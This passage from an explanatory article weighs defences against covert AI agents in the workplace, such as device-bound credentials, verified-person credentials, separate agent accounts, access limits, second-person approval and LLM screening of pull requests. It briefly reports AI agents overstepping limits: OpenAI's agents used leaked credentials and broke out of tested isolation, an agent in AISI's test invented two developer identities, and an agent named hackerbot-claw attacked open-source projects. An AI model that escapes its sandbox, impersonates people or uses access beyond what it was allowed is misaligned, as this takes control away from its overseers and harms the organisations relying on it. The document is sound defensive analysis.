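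You also can't tell from a signature what the agent is doing. The undeclared agent's email in TechNadu's report passed the standard checks that a message comes from the domain it names. The domain was genuine, and the checks don't test whether a person wrote the message.

### Credentials for devices and people

An employer could instead require its people to log in with device-bound credentials, in which a chip in the laptop holds a secret key designed never to leave it. At login, the server sends a random number and the chip signs it with the key, so a thief who has only the password can't log in from another machine. Device-bound credentials might also have slowed OpenAI's agents, which used 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally left public.

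But the chip proves only that the right laptop is taking part. Amazon's impostor worked through a laptop Amazon had sent out, so he would have passed the check.

A verified-person credential goes further, because an issuer checks somebody's passport and face, then ties the credential to their fingerprint or another test that they are present. Some designs let the holder prove that they are a real person with only one such credential without revealing their name, which would suit a public platform such as GitHub. Under such a scheme, the agent in AISI's test would have needed credentials from two people to support its two invented developers. The credential doesn't show who is typing, but it makes it much harder for an agent to pose as many people.

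A fingerprint check obviously won't stop people who lend their accounts, like the North Koreans who win a job and pay a freelancer to do it. A willing account holder can give a fingerprint at nine in the morning and leave an agent to work until five. The employer can ask for the fingerprint again before a large payment or a change to important code, but this shows only that the person was there and agreed. They may not have read what they agreed to, and the more often people are asked, the less carefully they are likely to read.

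These credentials also burden honest workers. Some people have no suitable documents, and some can't use a fingerprint or face scanner. An employer would need another way to verify them that is just as reliable and doesn't treat them as suspects.

### Separate accounts for agents

If every approved agent has its own account, the employer's logs become much easier to read. The account of the programmer whose agent saves changes until 3 am would show only her own activity. Suppose a detector finds agent-like activity in 500 workers' accounts, and 480 of those cases come from approved tools running under their users' names. If those tools had separate accounts, the employer would have 20 cases to look into.

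The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) recommends treating every agent as an insider with its own identity and limited privileges. This gives the employer somebody to ask about each agent and a way to switch it off. The approach works only for registered agents. If registration takes three weeks, workers will probably run agents under their own names, and those harmless undeclared agents will hide any harmful ones.

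Registration also doesn't make an agent behave. Both AISI and OpenAI knew that they were running agents, and this didn't prevent either incident.

### Limits on what any account may do

A major advantage of access rules is that they don't depend on who is behind the account. If no single account can send a large payment or publish code, no agent, dishonest employee or thief can do either alone. AISI is adding finer controls on internet access to its tests, and OpenAI is isolating its evaluations more strictly.

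Such limits miss harm done through a series of permitted steps. Netskope's *When the Attacker Is Your Own Model* cites Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, who argues that a list of allowed actions would have approved each of the OpenAI agents' moves. Netskope concludes that companies need behavioural analytics. The argument is reasonable, but employers should read it as a sales pitch too. Limits can also have flaws. OpenAI had tested the isolation around its agents, but they got through it using previously unknown weaknesses.

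Gadi Evron, who runs the security company Knostic, wants controls inside the agents. In Piracy Monitor's *First publicly documented fully autonomous attack by an AI model*, he argues for watching their actions and decisions "rather than relying on external telemetry or sandboxing". OpenAI has some evidence that the software around a model matters. In a later test, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when it ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. A developer can do this for its own agents, but an employer can't add controls to an agent it doesn't know it has.

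Requiring a second person's approval is probably the most useful limit for an ordinary employer. The approver should be somebody the company has met, because one operator with two invented workers could otherwise satisfy the rule alone. The approver also has to judge the work itself, as Demir did, and give little weight to how many accounts vouch for it.

Software can do some of that judging. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, at the software company Datadog, describe a system that uses language models to screen nearly 10,000 pull requests a week for malicious content. It led them to contributions from hackerbot-claw, an AI agent that was attacking open-source projects. The system looks for harmful code from anybody, so it doesn't need to recognise an agent and wouldn't lose accuracy if the agent typed more like a person. But it would let through a covert agent whose code was harmless.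 That may be acceptable to an employer that mainly fears sabotage, but one that has promised a client that only vetted people will work on the code still has to find out who worked on it.
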